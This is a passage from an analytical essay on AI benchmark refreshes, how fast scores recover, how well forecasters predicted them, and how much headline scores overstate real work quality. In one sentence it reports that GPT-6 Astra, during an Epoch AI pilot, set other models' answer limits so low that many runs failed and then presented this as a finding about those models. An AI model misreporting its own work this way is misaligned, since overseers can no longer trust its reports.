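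People remain the best check, and they have given lower scores. The highest human-graded score on Steel.dev's list, which runs to April 2026, is 78.7%, for Yutori's Navigator. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge scored the same agent at 64.7%. In their own study, the judge's success rates differed from people's by an average of 3.8 points. For newer agents the difference is often over 10 points, usually because the judge scores them too low, though it scored Claude 4.5 higher than people did, by four points.

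The harness matters at least as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 runs with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best run used GPT-5 and scored 42.3%, well below Operator's score in April. A forecaster following only that table in October 2025 would have concluded that web agents had got worse. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 65.8%, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, while Steel.dev lists the same model at 90.5% in a different setup. That gap of about 25 points is larger than most of the progress forecasters would want to measure.

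The newest open agents still do better on the old test. The largest version of MolmoWeb 2, which the research institute Ai2 released in December 2026, scored 94.2% on WebVoyager and 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web. In logits, that gap is 1.7, almost the same as Operator's in 2025. The similar gaps are consistent with the new test being harder by a fixed amount, although different judges scored the two agents.

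Tasks on live websites can stop working as the sites change, a problem that puzzles and proofs don't have. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the 2023 benchmark they based theirs on, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They promised to replace broken tasks with similar ones, so a benchmark can slowly change while keeping the same name.

### Where scores stayed low

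None of the replacement tests described so far is known to have kept leading models near zero for a full year. Recovery was relatively slow on FrontierMath, where published scores on Tiers 1–3 took 16 months to reach 50%. It was also slow on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 42.7% without tools in March 2026, more than a year after the test's launch. Both tests contained many faulty questions, which hold scores down however good the models are. A long stay below 50% may therefore be due as much to errors in the answer key as to the limits of AI.

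Several newer tests have low scores but are too recent to show whether those scores will recover. *WebRetriever* (July 2026) reports that web agents completed an average of 21.1% of its basic navigation tasks, as graded by humans. One of the better performers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Scores on a test first run with year-old models may seem to recover suddenly when someone tries current ones.

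EBR-bench, also from July, has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. At launch, Epoch AI reported little evidence of learning so far. The benchmark tests an ability that most others don't measure, but it isn't a refresh, because it has no predecessor on which models did well. If its scores are still low in mid-2027, that will be better evidence of a lasting weakness than any of the collapses above.

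Making a benchmark harder doesn't seem to guarantee that scores will recover slowly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of a test in which models operate a desktop computer. An average task now takes an agent more than 250 steps, up from fewer than 30. The new version came out in June. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that an agent called Sai had reached 73% by the end of August.

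### Which collapses people remember

Any list like this one is biased toward tests where scores fell a long way and then recovered, because those are the tests people still discuss. A refresh that lowers scores by five points doesn't prompt a paper like "An Illusion of Progress?", and a test on which scores barely move for two years drops out of the news.

The effect can be large. Suppose that half of 100 new tests recover within a year, and that a writer hears about 80% of the recoveries but 20% of the rest. The writer will know of 40 recoveries and 10 failures, and will put the recovery rate at 80% instead of the true 50%. BBEH may be one of the tests that writers don't hear about, because few people are checking whether its scores are now high or low.

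Developers strengthen the bias by choosing which results to publish, since they have little reason to announce a poor score. A chart of the best published results also reflects the most favourable harness and judge for each one. Leaderboards can create the opposite bias if they stop adding models and leave an old, low score on display.

The episodes also aren't independent. Apart from OSWorld 2.0, all the tests in the table below came out between November 2024 and July 2025, as reasoning models were spreading, and many of the same models raised scores on several of them. The quick recoveries among them are therefore closer to one observation about reasoning models than to several about benchmarks. By contrast, ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and language models still scored 5% five years later.

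A better sample would include every new test launched in a given year, chosen before anyone knew how the scores would develop. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues comes closer to this because it didn't select benchmarks for dramatic falls. Most of its benchmarks under two years old were not saturated. The survey measures crowding, not recovery, and it includes tests that were not refreshes, but it is still a reason not to assume that scores on a new test normally recover within a year.

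The table counts months from launch to the first known score at each level, so the true times may be shorter.

| New test | Launch | Months to 50% | Months to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO proofs | March 2025 | 4, at the international olympiad | 4, at the international olympiad |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 16 | Probably 19 or fewer, judging by Tier 4 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 11, after corrections | 11, after corrections |
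| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | 0 by ordinary average; unknown by official score | Unknown |
| Online-Mind2Web | April 2025 | 0 | 5 by developers' reports; not by human grading as of April 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Under 3 | Not by late August 2026 |

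## Could the recoveries have been forecast?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Extrapolating earlier scores linearly in logits would often have been more accurate, but the prediction depends heavily on which early scores the forecaster uses.

### How forecasters have done since 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and the rest were experts in the subjects covered. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, including four about AI's test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had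 assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters much more so. All four mistakes came from underestimating the same general improvement in language models, so they aren't independent.

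Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This is only weak evidence about benchmarks. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules, whereas predicting no change on MATH would have been very wrong.

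Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. In early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best end-of-year scores on five benchmarks, and 421 replied. Epoch AI reviewed the results and found the median forecasts fairly accurate. The last column below gives the errors in logits, which are negative where the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error in logits |
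|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |

The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, is a set of machine-learning problems scored on a different scale. The forecast of 1.1 was very close to the result of 1.13.

The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were probably much more optimistic about AI than the 2022 group. They also had the advantage of knowing about reasoning models, which had just arrived.

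The forecasters' biggest miss was on Cybench. Based on the few dozen explanations they gave, Epoch AI suspects that many hadn't extended the existing trend. Some also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny they would bring.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

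His own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025, when GPT-5 could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most others from the same panel.

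The comparison on FrontierMath is a bit unfair to him, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. If a third of the original problems were unsolvable, then 94% on the corrected set would have been about 63% on the old one, which is still nearly twice his forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. On the logit scale those two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

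Some accurate forecasts are weak evidence that scores could be predicted in advance. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for the best score by 2025. Their final forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so by the end forecasters could look up the score.

### Bets on ARC-AGI-3

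On the prediction market Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. A small market there, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, opened when no model had reached 1%. A copy from between mid-April and the end of June 2026 shows a 15% chance of a model reaching 50% before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027.

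GPT-6 Astra passed 50% at the start of September. The crowd's median date was about four months later, around the end of December, which is a good forecast given how little evidence there was. But the crowd was very unsure, giving a 52% chance that a model would pass 50% by the January deadline. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Here it is (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

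Traders did worse on a harder question, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*. With about seven months of the year left, the market's probability was 16%, and one trader put the chance below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%, according to ARC Prize, which defines the human baseline as 100%. If that result counts, the 16% forecast has a Brier score of 0.71. The result may not count, because the model used its provider's harness and the question doesn't specify which harness is allowed. The best score on the standard harness is 81.2%.

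Several traders were betting on the scoring rule as much as on AI. One expected models to finish nearly all the games by the end of the year but to score only 4% to 25% because they would waste moves. The benchmark's designers had also overestimated how many moves models would waste.

The rules also changed while people were betting. When ARC Prize adopted a more lenient human baseline in April, the creator of the 50% market switched to the new rules because nobody outside the foundation could calculate scores under the old ones. The change was tiny compared with what happened later, but forecasters can't assume that a new benchmark's rules will stay the same.

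### Did the low launch scores mislead people?

Low scores on new benchmark versions misled some forecasters. The Effective Altruism Forum post about o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 predicted slow progress directly from that low score. But one post can't show how forecasters in general react.

The AI Digest survey is evidence against the idea that low starting scores drew forecasts down. If they had, the forecast for FrontierMath should have been the worst underestimate, since its score was only 2% when the survey opened. Instead, that forecast was the most accurate of the four in the table. However, OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, so many forecasters probably weren't starting from 2%.

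The Manifold bets are no clearer. Traders gave a 52% chance of reaching 50% within nine months of launch, so scores below 1% can't have discouraged them much. In the market on human-level scores, traders had earlier offered to bet against AI at prices of 60% and 66%, so the price may have fallen a long way to reach its later 16%. Two months of scores near zero could have caused that drop, but traders were also finding out how strict the human baseline was.

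The evidence so far can't show whether low launch scores make forecasters too pessimistic or whether forecasters are pessimistic about AI in general. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people about the same ability just before and just after a benchmark refresh.

### Predicting ARC-AGI-3 from two scores

Suppose a forecaster on 9 July 2026 knew only two scores on ARC-AGI-3: 0.5% at launch on 25 March, and the new record of 7.8%. What should they have expected for 3 September, 56 days later?

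The simplest method extends a straight line in percentage points. The score had risen by 7.3 points in 106 days, so it should rise by another 3.9 points and reach about 12%.

The second method extends a straight line in logits:

25 March: ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29

9 July: ln(0.078/0.922) = −2.47

Daily rise: (−2.47 + 5.29) ÷ 106 = 0.0266

3 September: −2.47 + 56 × 0.0266 = −0.98, which is a score of 27%

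The actual result was 62.7% on the standard harness. The logit line came closer but was still 36 points too low, because the score had risen 3.0 logits in 56 days, about twice as fast as before.

The logit forecast looks much better when its error is measured in time. Its line reaches 62.7% on 29 October, eight weeks late, while the percentage-point line doesn't get there until September 2028. The logit line also puts the score at 81% in early December, matching the standard-harness record at that time. The match is partly luck, because the model that set the record came out on 9 November, when the line was at 69%.

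On the day GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would show the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. This projection, though meant mockingly, was better than most serious forecasts.

### Why the better method fell short

A forecaster who draws a line through two scores is assuming steady progress, but record scores rise in steps, when companies release models. Astra belonged to a new generation of models, and a forecaster could have known that a new generation was likely without knowing how good it would be. The forecast also depends heavily on which two scores the forecaster chooses.

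| Scores used | Logit forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (25 March) and 7.8% (9 July) | 27% |
| 0.37% (25 March) and 7.8% (9 July) | 31% |
| 1.5% (1 June) and 7.8% (9 July) | 51% |
| 0.5% (25 March) and 30.2% (24 July) | 66% |
| 7.8% (9 July) and 30.2% (24 July) | 97% |

The 0.37% is the best launch-week score in Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. When scores are this close to zero, even that difference of about a tenth of a percentage point changes the forecast by 4 points. Forecasters who waited fifteen days for Claude Opus 5's result would have been very accurate if they drew the line from the launch, but far too high if they used only the two latest records.

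With only the launch score in March, the forecaster could hardly have predicted the recovery. Combining Epoch AI's general trend of 0.55 units of ability a year with a steep slope of 4 gives a forecast of 1.3% for September. Nothing at launch showed that the slope would be much steeper than 4, or that something besides general ability would help.

Part of the error comes from treating the ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate. Logits suit a test where a model passes or fails each task, but ARC-AGI-3 also takes points off for extra moves. A model that finished every level would have a success rate of 100%, but it would score 7.8% if it used 3.6 times as many moves as a human and 62.7% if it used 1.26 times as many.

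Human players run into the same problem. One Manifold trader finished all eight levels of a game in 469 moves, against a baseline total of 577, and still scored only 76.6%. The trader had used more moves than the baseline on a couple of levels, and under the original rules better play on the others couldn't make up for it.

The weighting of the levels also speeds up the rise. In a five-level game, a model that plays as efficiently as people scores 7% for finishing one level, 20% for two, 40% for three, 67% for four and 100% for all five. Each level adds more than the one before, so scores would accelerate if each newer model got just one level further than the last. Frontier models tend to play efficiently once they understand a game, so this effect probably mattered more than wasted moves did.

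The July score may also have been a poor starting point for a forecast, because the standard harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol from showing some of its ability. Once newer models took better notes, part of that ability could show up in the scores all at once.

### Predicting SWE-bench Pro

Each SWE-bench Pro task is either passed or failed, so logits suit it better. The published record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a rise from −1.19 to 1.41, or 2.6 logits, about a third of a logit a month. (R&D World (2026) credits the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and gives Claude Fable 5, its more widely discussed sibling, 80.0%.)

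After the fact the line looks tidy, but a forecaster near the start would have had trouble finding it. With L₁ as the first score in logits, L₂ as the second, t as the months between them and T as the months from the first score to the forecast date, the prediction is:

forecast = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁) × T/t

The forecast multiplies any error in the second score by T/t. If the second score comes three months after launch and the forecast is for eight months after launch, an error of 0.3 logits in the score becomes an error of 0.8 logits in the forecast.

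For the second score on Scale AI's own leaderboard, a forecaster could have used the 43.7% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got in late 2025. Scale AI had loosened its limits on turns and spending by then, so a careful forecaster would have wanted GPT-5's score under the looser limits as the starting point. Scale AI reported that score as 36.3% in one place and 41.8% in another. The table shows the forecast that results from each choice for eight months after launch.

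| Starting score for GPT-5 | If the second score came after two months | If it came after three |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3%, tight limits | 93% | 79% |
| 36.3%, looser limits | 66% | 57% |
| 41.8%, looser limits | 50% | 47% |

The forecasts range from 47% to 93%, and that range doesn't account for chance in the scores. With 731 tasks, chance moves a single score by only 3 or 4 points, so the testing conditions were the bigger problem.

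Both forecasts were about right, but for different records. The 57% forecast, which came from comparing like with like, was close to 59.1%, the best score on Scale AI's standard ranking in June 2026. The 79% forecast was close to the 80.3% that followed, but it came from comparing a score under tight limits with one under looser limits, and the 80.3% came from yet another setup, Anthropic's own harness. A forecaster has to know which record will be used to settle the question before extrapolating from earlier scores.

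More data didn't reliably improve forecasts. AI Stats, a site that records scores by date, lists GPT-5.3 Codex at 56.8% on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 at 57.7% a month later. A line from the launch score through the February result predicts about 80% eight months after launch. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April, but a line through the February and March results predicts only 61% for early June, and anyone looking at those two results might have concluded that progress had stalled.

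The pace held up well after the summer. At a third of a logit a month, the record would have risen from 80.3% in June to about 95% in early November. According to FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.0% that month.

### When the line runs too high

Trend lines can also be too optimistic, and broken tasks are one cause. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% at the benchmark's launch in November 2024 to 24.8% with GPT-5 in August 2025. A logit line through those two scores predicts 59% for the end of 2025 and 74% for early March 2026. The actual scores were 40.7% and 50.0%, each around 20 points lower than predicted.

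If a third of the problems were impossible, each of those scores should be multiplied by 1.5. Redrawing the line with corrected scores cuts the errors to between 10 and 13 points, so the broken problems may explain about half of the shortfall, and the rest was slower progress than the line implied. A forecaster who trusted the original line would have been badly wrong for months. The record then caught up, partly because Epoch AI repaired the benchmark. The original line gives 95% for September 2026, and Todd's figure for that month is 94%.

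Broken tasks may also explain why the AI Digest forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this at the time, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems it tested, but OpenAI's later audit found more faulty tasks than Epoch AI had assumed. Even so, the forecast of 88% was too early rather than impossible, since R&D World lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 93.9%.

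The last few tasks on a benchmark are sometimes hard. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, beating the previous record of 54%. Traders in the Manifold market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* then put the chance of passing 90% before April at 57%. One trader who was still partly betting against it argued that the remaining puzzles were the most resistant to pattern-matching and that Deep Think already used enormous computing power.

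The price on Manifold later fell to 18%. Claude Fable 5 was still at 89.2% in June, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July, so the rise from 84.6% to 90% probably took about five months. On the logit scale, that rise is about a third as large as the one from 54% to 84.6%. It was small but not trivial, and six weeks was very little time for it.

Forecasts can also be too high because forecasters misjudge a question's conditions. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* asked about the foundation's contest, where entries had to be open-source and run on about $50 of computing. Some traders had first wondered whether any company's model would count. Traders offered to bet against a winning score of at least 50% at probabilities of 50% and 60%, which suggests that they expected others to think it at least that likely. The winning score was 24%, while a system built on Gemini 3 Pro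 reached 54% outside the contest that December.

The crowd was too pessimistic about 2026. A related price on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* implied a 30% chance that someone would claim the grand prize before January 2027. Four teams passed the required 85% in time. Forecasters who were optimistic about 2025 seem to have been right about what small models could do, but expected it a year too early.

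A record can also stop rising because nobody runs the test. The top score in Scale AI's standard ranking for SWE-bench Pro was 61.5% in September 2026, but according to Morph's page on the benchmark, the ranking had no entry for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. By then, developers were reporting scores of nearly 90%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted rapid progress would have lost a bet settled by that ranking. Something similar could have happened with RE-Bench, where the 2025 result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks because two other leading models had no scores.

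FutureSearch now asks what the best SWE-bench Pro score among Anthropic's generally available models will be at the end of May 2027. If the score keeps rising from 93.0% by a third of a logit a month, it will reach 99% by then. To score 99%, a model would have to pass nearly all of the 200 or more tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken, so a forecast a few points lower is safer.

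## By how much should a headline score be discounted?

A headline score needs no discount if the forecast is about the next score on the same test. For a matched fresh test, the discount is usually under half a logit. For real work it can be much larger, and in the best study of AI-written code it was more than two fifths of the score.

A flat percentage discount doesn't work across the whole range of scores. Taking 20% off every score would turn 95% into 76%, a bigger cut than any careful measurement of inflation supports, but would only turn 3% into 2.4%, which hardly matters. A model that solved every task would be credited with only 80%. Subtracting a fixed number of logits works better, because the cut in percentage points shrinks near both ends of the range. A discount of 0.5 logits turns 95% into 92%, 50% into 38% and 3% into 1.8%.

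### The next score on the same test

The forecast will be judged against the published score, even if that score is inflated. The forecaster should therefore extend the trend in logits, using scores obtained with the same harness and limits that will apply to the final result.

The trend does need an allowance for faulty tasks. If models can pass only a share c of the tasks, the forecaster can replace ln(p/(1−p)) with ln(p/(c−p)). If the record rose from 40% to 60% in four months, the forecast with no ceiling is 77% after four more months and 88% after eight. With a ceiling of 85%, it is 74% and then 80%. The ceiling makes little difference to a short forecast, but its effect grows as the forecast gets longer.

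Audits are a poor guide to a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI's estimate that 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken implied a limit near 70%, but Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 93.0%. Ceilings are hard to estimate partly because some faults lower scores while others raise them, and reviewers don't always agree on which fault a task has. OpenAI's engineers and its AI agents overlapped on the type of fault in only 74% of cases. A forecaster can calculate the trend with and without the audited ceiling and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

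### A score on a matched fresh test

The careful measurements found that scores were inflated by 0 to 8 points, with the strongest models near zero. For a model scoring 80%, 8 points is about 0.4 logits. Two recent models lost 13 and 16 points on altered coding tasks, which would be 0.7 to 0.8 logits at the same score. About 35 points of the web agent Browser Use's score, or 2 logits, came from lenient grading and shortcuts. The ranges below are rough judgements based on these cases.

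| Situation | Discount in logits | A headline score of 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written tasks, reliable grading | 0 to 0.2 | 77% to 80% |
| Public tasks, no other warning signs | 0 to 0.5 | 71% to 80% |
| Old public tasks, and models can recite answers | 0.3 to 1 | 60% to 75% |
| Lenient grading, or a harness tuned on the test's own tasks | Up to 2 | 35% or more |

A tuned harness belongs in the last row because its benefits can vanish on the next task, as happened with the Duke harness on ARC-AGI-3.

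Models know a lot about Slay the Spire, a video game that is nearly a decade old, so Epoch AI tested for recall by also having them play the 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

Top human players' win rates allow a rough correction for difficulty. These players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting of the original and about 95% in the sequel, a difference of 1.2 logits. If the sequel were easier for Astra by the same amount, Astra should have won 41% of runs. It won 35%, so knowing the old game may have raised its score on the original by about a quarter of a logit. That is within the range for public tasks, but the human figures are only estimates, and people have had less time to master the sequel, so the true effect could be larger.

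The right discount can also be negative, because a headline score can be too low. Astra could do much more than it showed on ARC Prize's standard harness, so a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning should expect better results than the standard score indicates.

### When passing the tests isn't enough

Coding benchmarks check whether a solution passes automated tests, but programmers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR has twice measured how much difference these other criteria make.

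METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without further changes.

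Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Four attempts is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, all four would fail one time in sixteen. The reviewers also weren't the maintainers who decide what gets merged, and these two projects have unusually high standards.

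METR's 2026 study fixed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing who had written them. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

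After that adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. The models had passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, so the adjusted rate was about 32%, a discount of 43%, or 1 logit.

Those two ways of stating the discount give the same result for a headline score of 56%, but not for other scores. For a model that passes 90% of the tests, a 43% discount gives 51% and a 1-logit discount gives 77%. The best model in the study passed about two thirds of the tasks, so we can't tell from the study which rule holds for the models of late 2026.

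METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that the problem is more common, in which case the true gap is somewhat smaller. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and some may have recognised the human patches. More importantly, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after the first review. METR says it isn't claiming that models can't write acceptable code.

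### Epoch AI's own office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried a broader standard by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt. Epoch AI's staff graded the results as they would a colleague's.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to Hong and colleagues. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about those models. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

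None of the six models that Hong tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. This is strong evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't mean a model is ready to do this work unsupervised, but weak evidence about how fast models are improving, because a model could improve a lot and still not meet the standard.

The sample is also small and comes from one unusual employer. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that work. Without that task, the results slightly understate AI's performance on the job as a whole.

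### A lower level or a slower trend?

These studies mostly measure today's discount, which is how far real performance lies below the headline score. A forecaster also needs to know whether the discount is growing. The table shows a made-up benchmark whose headline score starts at 10% and rises by 0.2 logits a month. In one column, real performance is always 20% below the headline score. In the other, the discount grows steadily from 20% to 50% over the first year and then stays there.

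| | Headline | Constant discount | Growing discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| After 6 months | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| After 12 months | 55% | 44% | 28% |
| Rise over the year, in logits | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Reaches 40% | Month 9 | Month 11 | Month 18 |

The constant discount hardly changes the growth rate. At low scores the odds almost equal the score, so multiplying by 0.8 lowers every logit by about 0.22 and leaves the differences between them nearly unchanged. This no longer works near the ceiling, since real performance could never exceed 80%. With the constant discount, real performance reaches 40% two months later than the headline score does. The growing discount cuts the year's rise by more than a third and lengthens the delay to nine months.

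METR's study gives some support for a discount that grows over time. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the standard error was 5.5, so this could be chance. Among only the models that held the record at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied by project, and on scikit-learn, a machine-learning tool, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

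Even a constant percentage discount would make scores rise more slowly in percentage points. The models' scores on the automated tests rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months, or roughly 27 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted 43% fewer solutions than passed the tests, the share they accepted would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly, a larger difference than METR observed.

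METR also converted the scores into time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

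METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement for Sonnet 4.5. The ratio was smallest for the oldest model and followed no steady trend in later models. METR considers the difference in level robust but the difference in trend far too noisy to interpret.

Freelance work offers a different check. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt complete freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that a panel of 40 judges decided at launch whether a reasonable client would accept the results. They accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026).

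That is a rise of 2 logits in about eight months, or a quarter of a logit a month, compared with a third of a logit a month on SWE-bench Pro. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article puts the number of projects at 240, so the launch score reflects only six successes. Allowing for chance, the monthly pace could be from 0.14 to 0.36 logits. The index therefore doesn't clearly show that AI's ability to do acceptable freelance work is improving more slowly than its benchmark scores. But the index is itself a benchmark, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

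To settle the question, researchers would need the same kind of experts to judge successive generations of models on the same tasks over a year or more, alongside the automated tests. If the gap in logits stayed flat, the discount would affect only the level, but if it widened, the discount would also slow the trend.

The sample would have to be larger than METR's. In the made-up example, the growing discount widens the gap by about 0.9 logits over the year. With 95 tasks and independent errors, the standard error of that change would be about 0.6, so chance could easily hide the change. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.26. Comparing both verdicts on the same patches would reduce the noise further.

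FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that the company Cognition published in June 2026, could supply this kind of data. More than 20 maintainers helped build it, and AI Beat (2026) reports that each task comes with a maintainer's own grading criteria, including whether the change works and whether it risks breaking other code. For the comparison, Cognition would have to keep the tasks and criteria fixed, and someone would have to publish each new model's automated test results alongside its full grade.

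### The case for a larger discount

Developers train models against automatic checks, so the skills those checks measure may improve fastest, as METR suggested in 2025. In its small sample, bad formatting was about as common in patches that passed the tests (75%) as in patches that failed (73%), so passing tests may be a poor sign of quality in other respects. If training keeps raising test results without improving anything else, headline scores will need a larger discount.

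Making tasks more realistic may not solve this. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* calls GDPval the most promising candidate for a leading indicator of job automation, but argues that it failed like the others, because models beat the human standard soon after release and still couldn't take over the jobs.

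A high average grade can hide how seldom a model fully completes a task. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports that most leading models averaged 85% to 91% on Revenue Bench, Rox's test of sales work, but fully completed only about 30% of tasks. Rox sells sales software, so it has a stake in how people see the problem, but the gap is plausible. If a task has nine independent requirements and a model meets each one 88% of the time, it meets all nine 32% of the time.

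The same arithmetic limits how long a large discount can last. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time would complete 63% of the tasks, and at 98% it would complete 83%. A gain of 10 points in the average grade would close most of the gap.

### The case for no discount

METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems that maintainers found. If a company also lets a model revise its work after review, the discount may be much smaller than 43%, but nobody has measured it under those conditions.

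A stronger reason is that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, even when they worked from headline scores. If their forecasts are already too low, discounting the scores further will make them worse. Some scores are also too low to start with, because of broken tasks or a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

These arguments are persuasive about the trend, and there is no good evidence for discounting it. They are less persuasive about the level of performance on unsupervised work, because METR, Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index all found that most results fell short of what a professional would accept. Discounting the level matters most to someone deciding what to hand over to a model today. It may matter little for a forecast, since 1 logit is only three or four months of progress at the pace of SWE-bench Pro or the Remote Labor Index.

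### What to do on the day of a collapse

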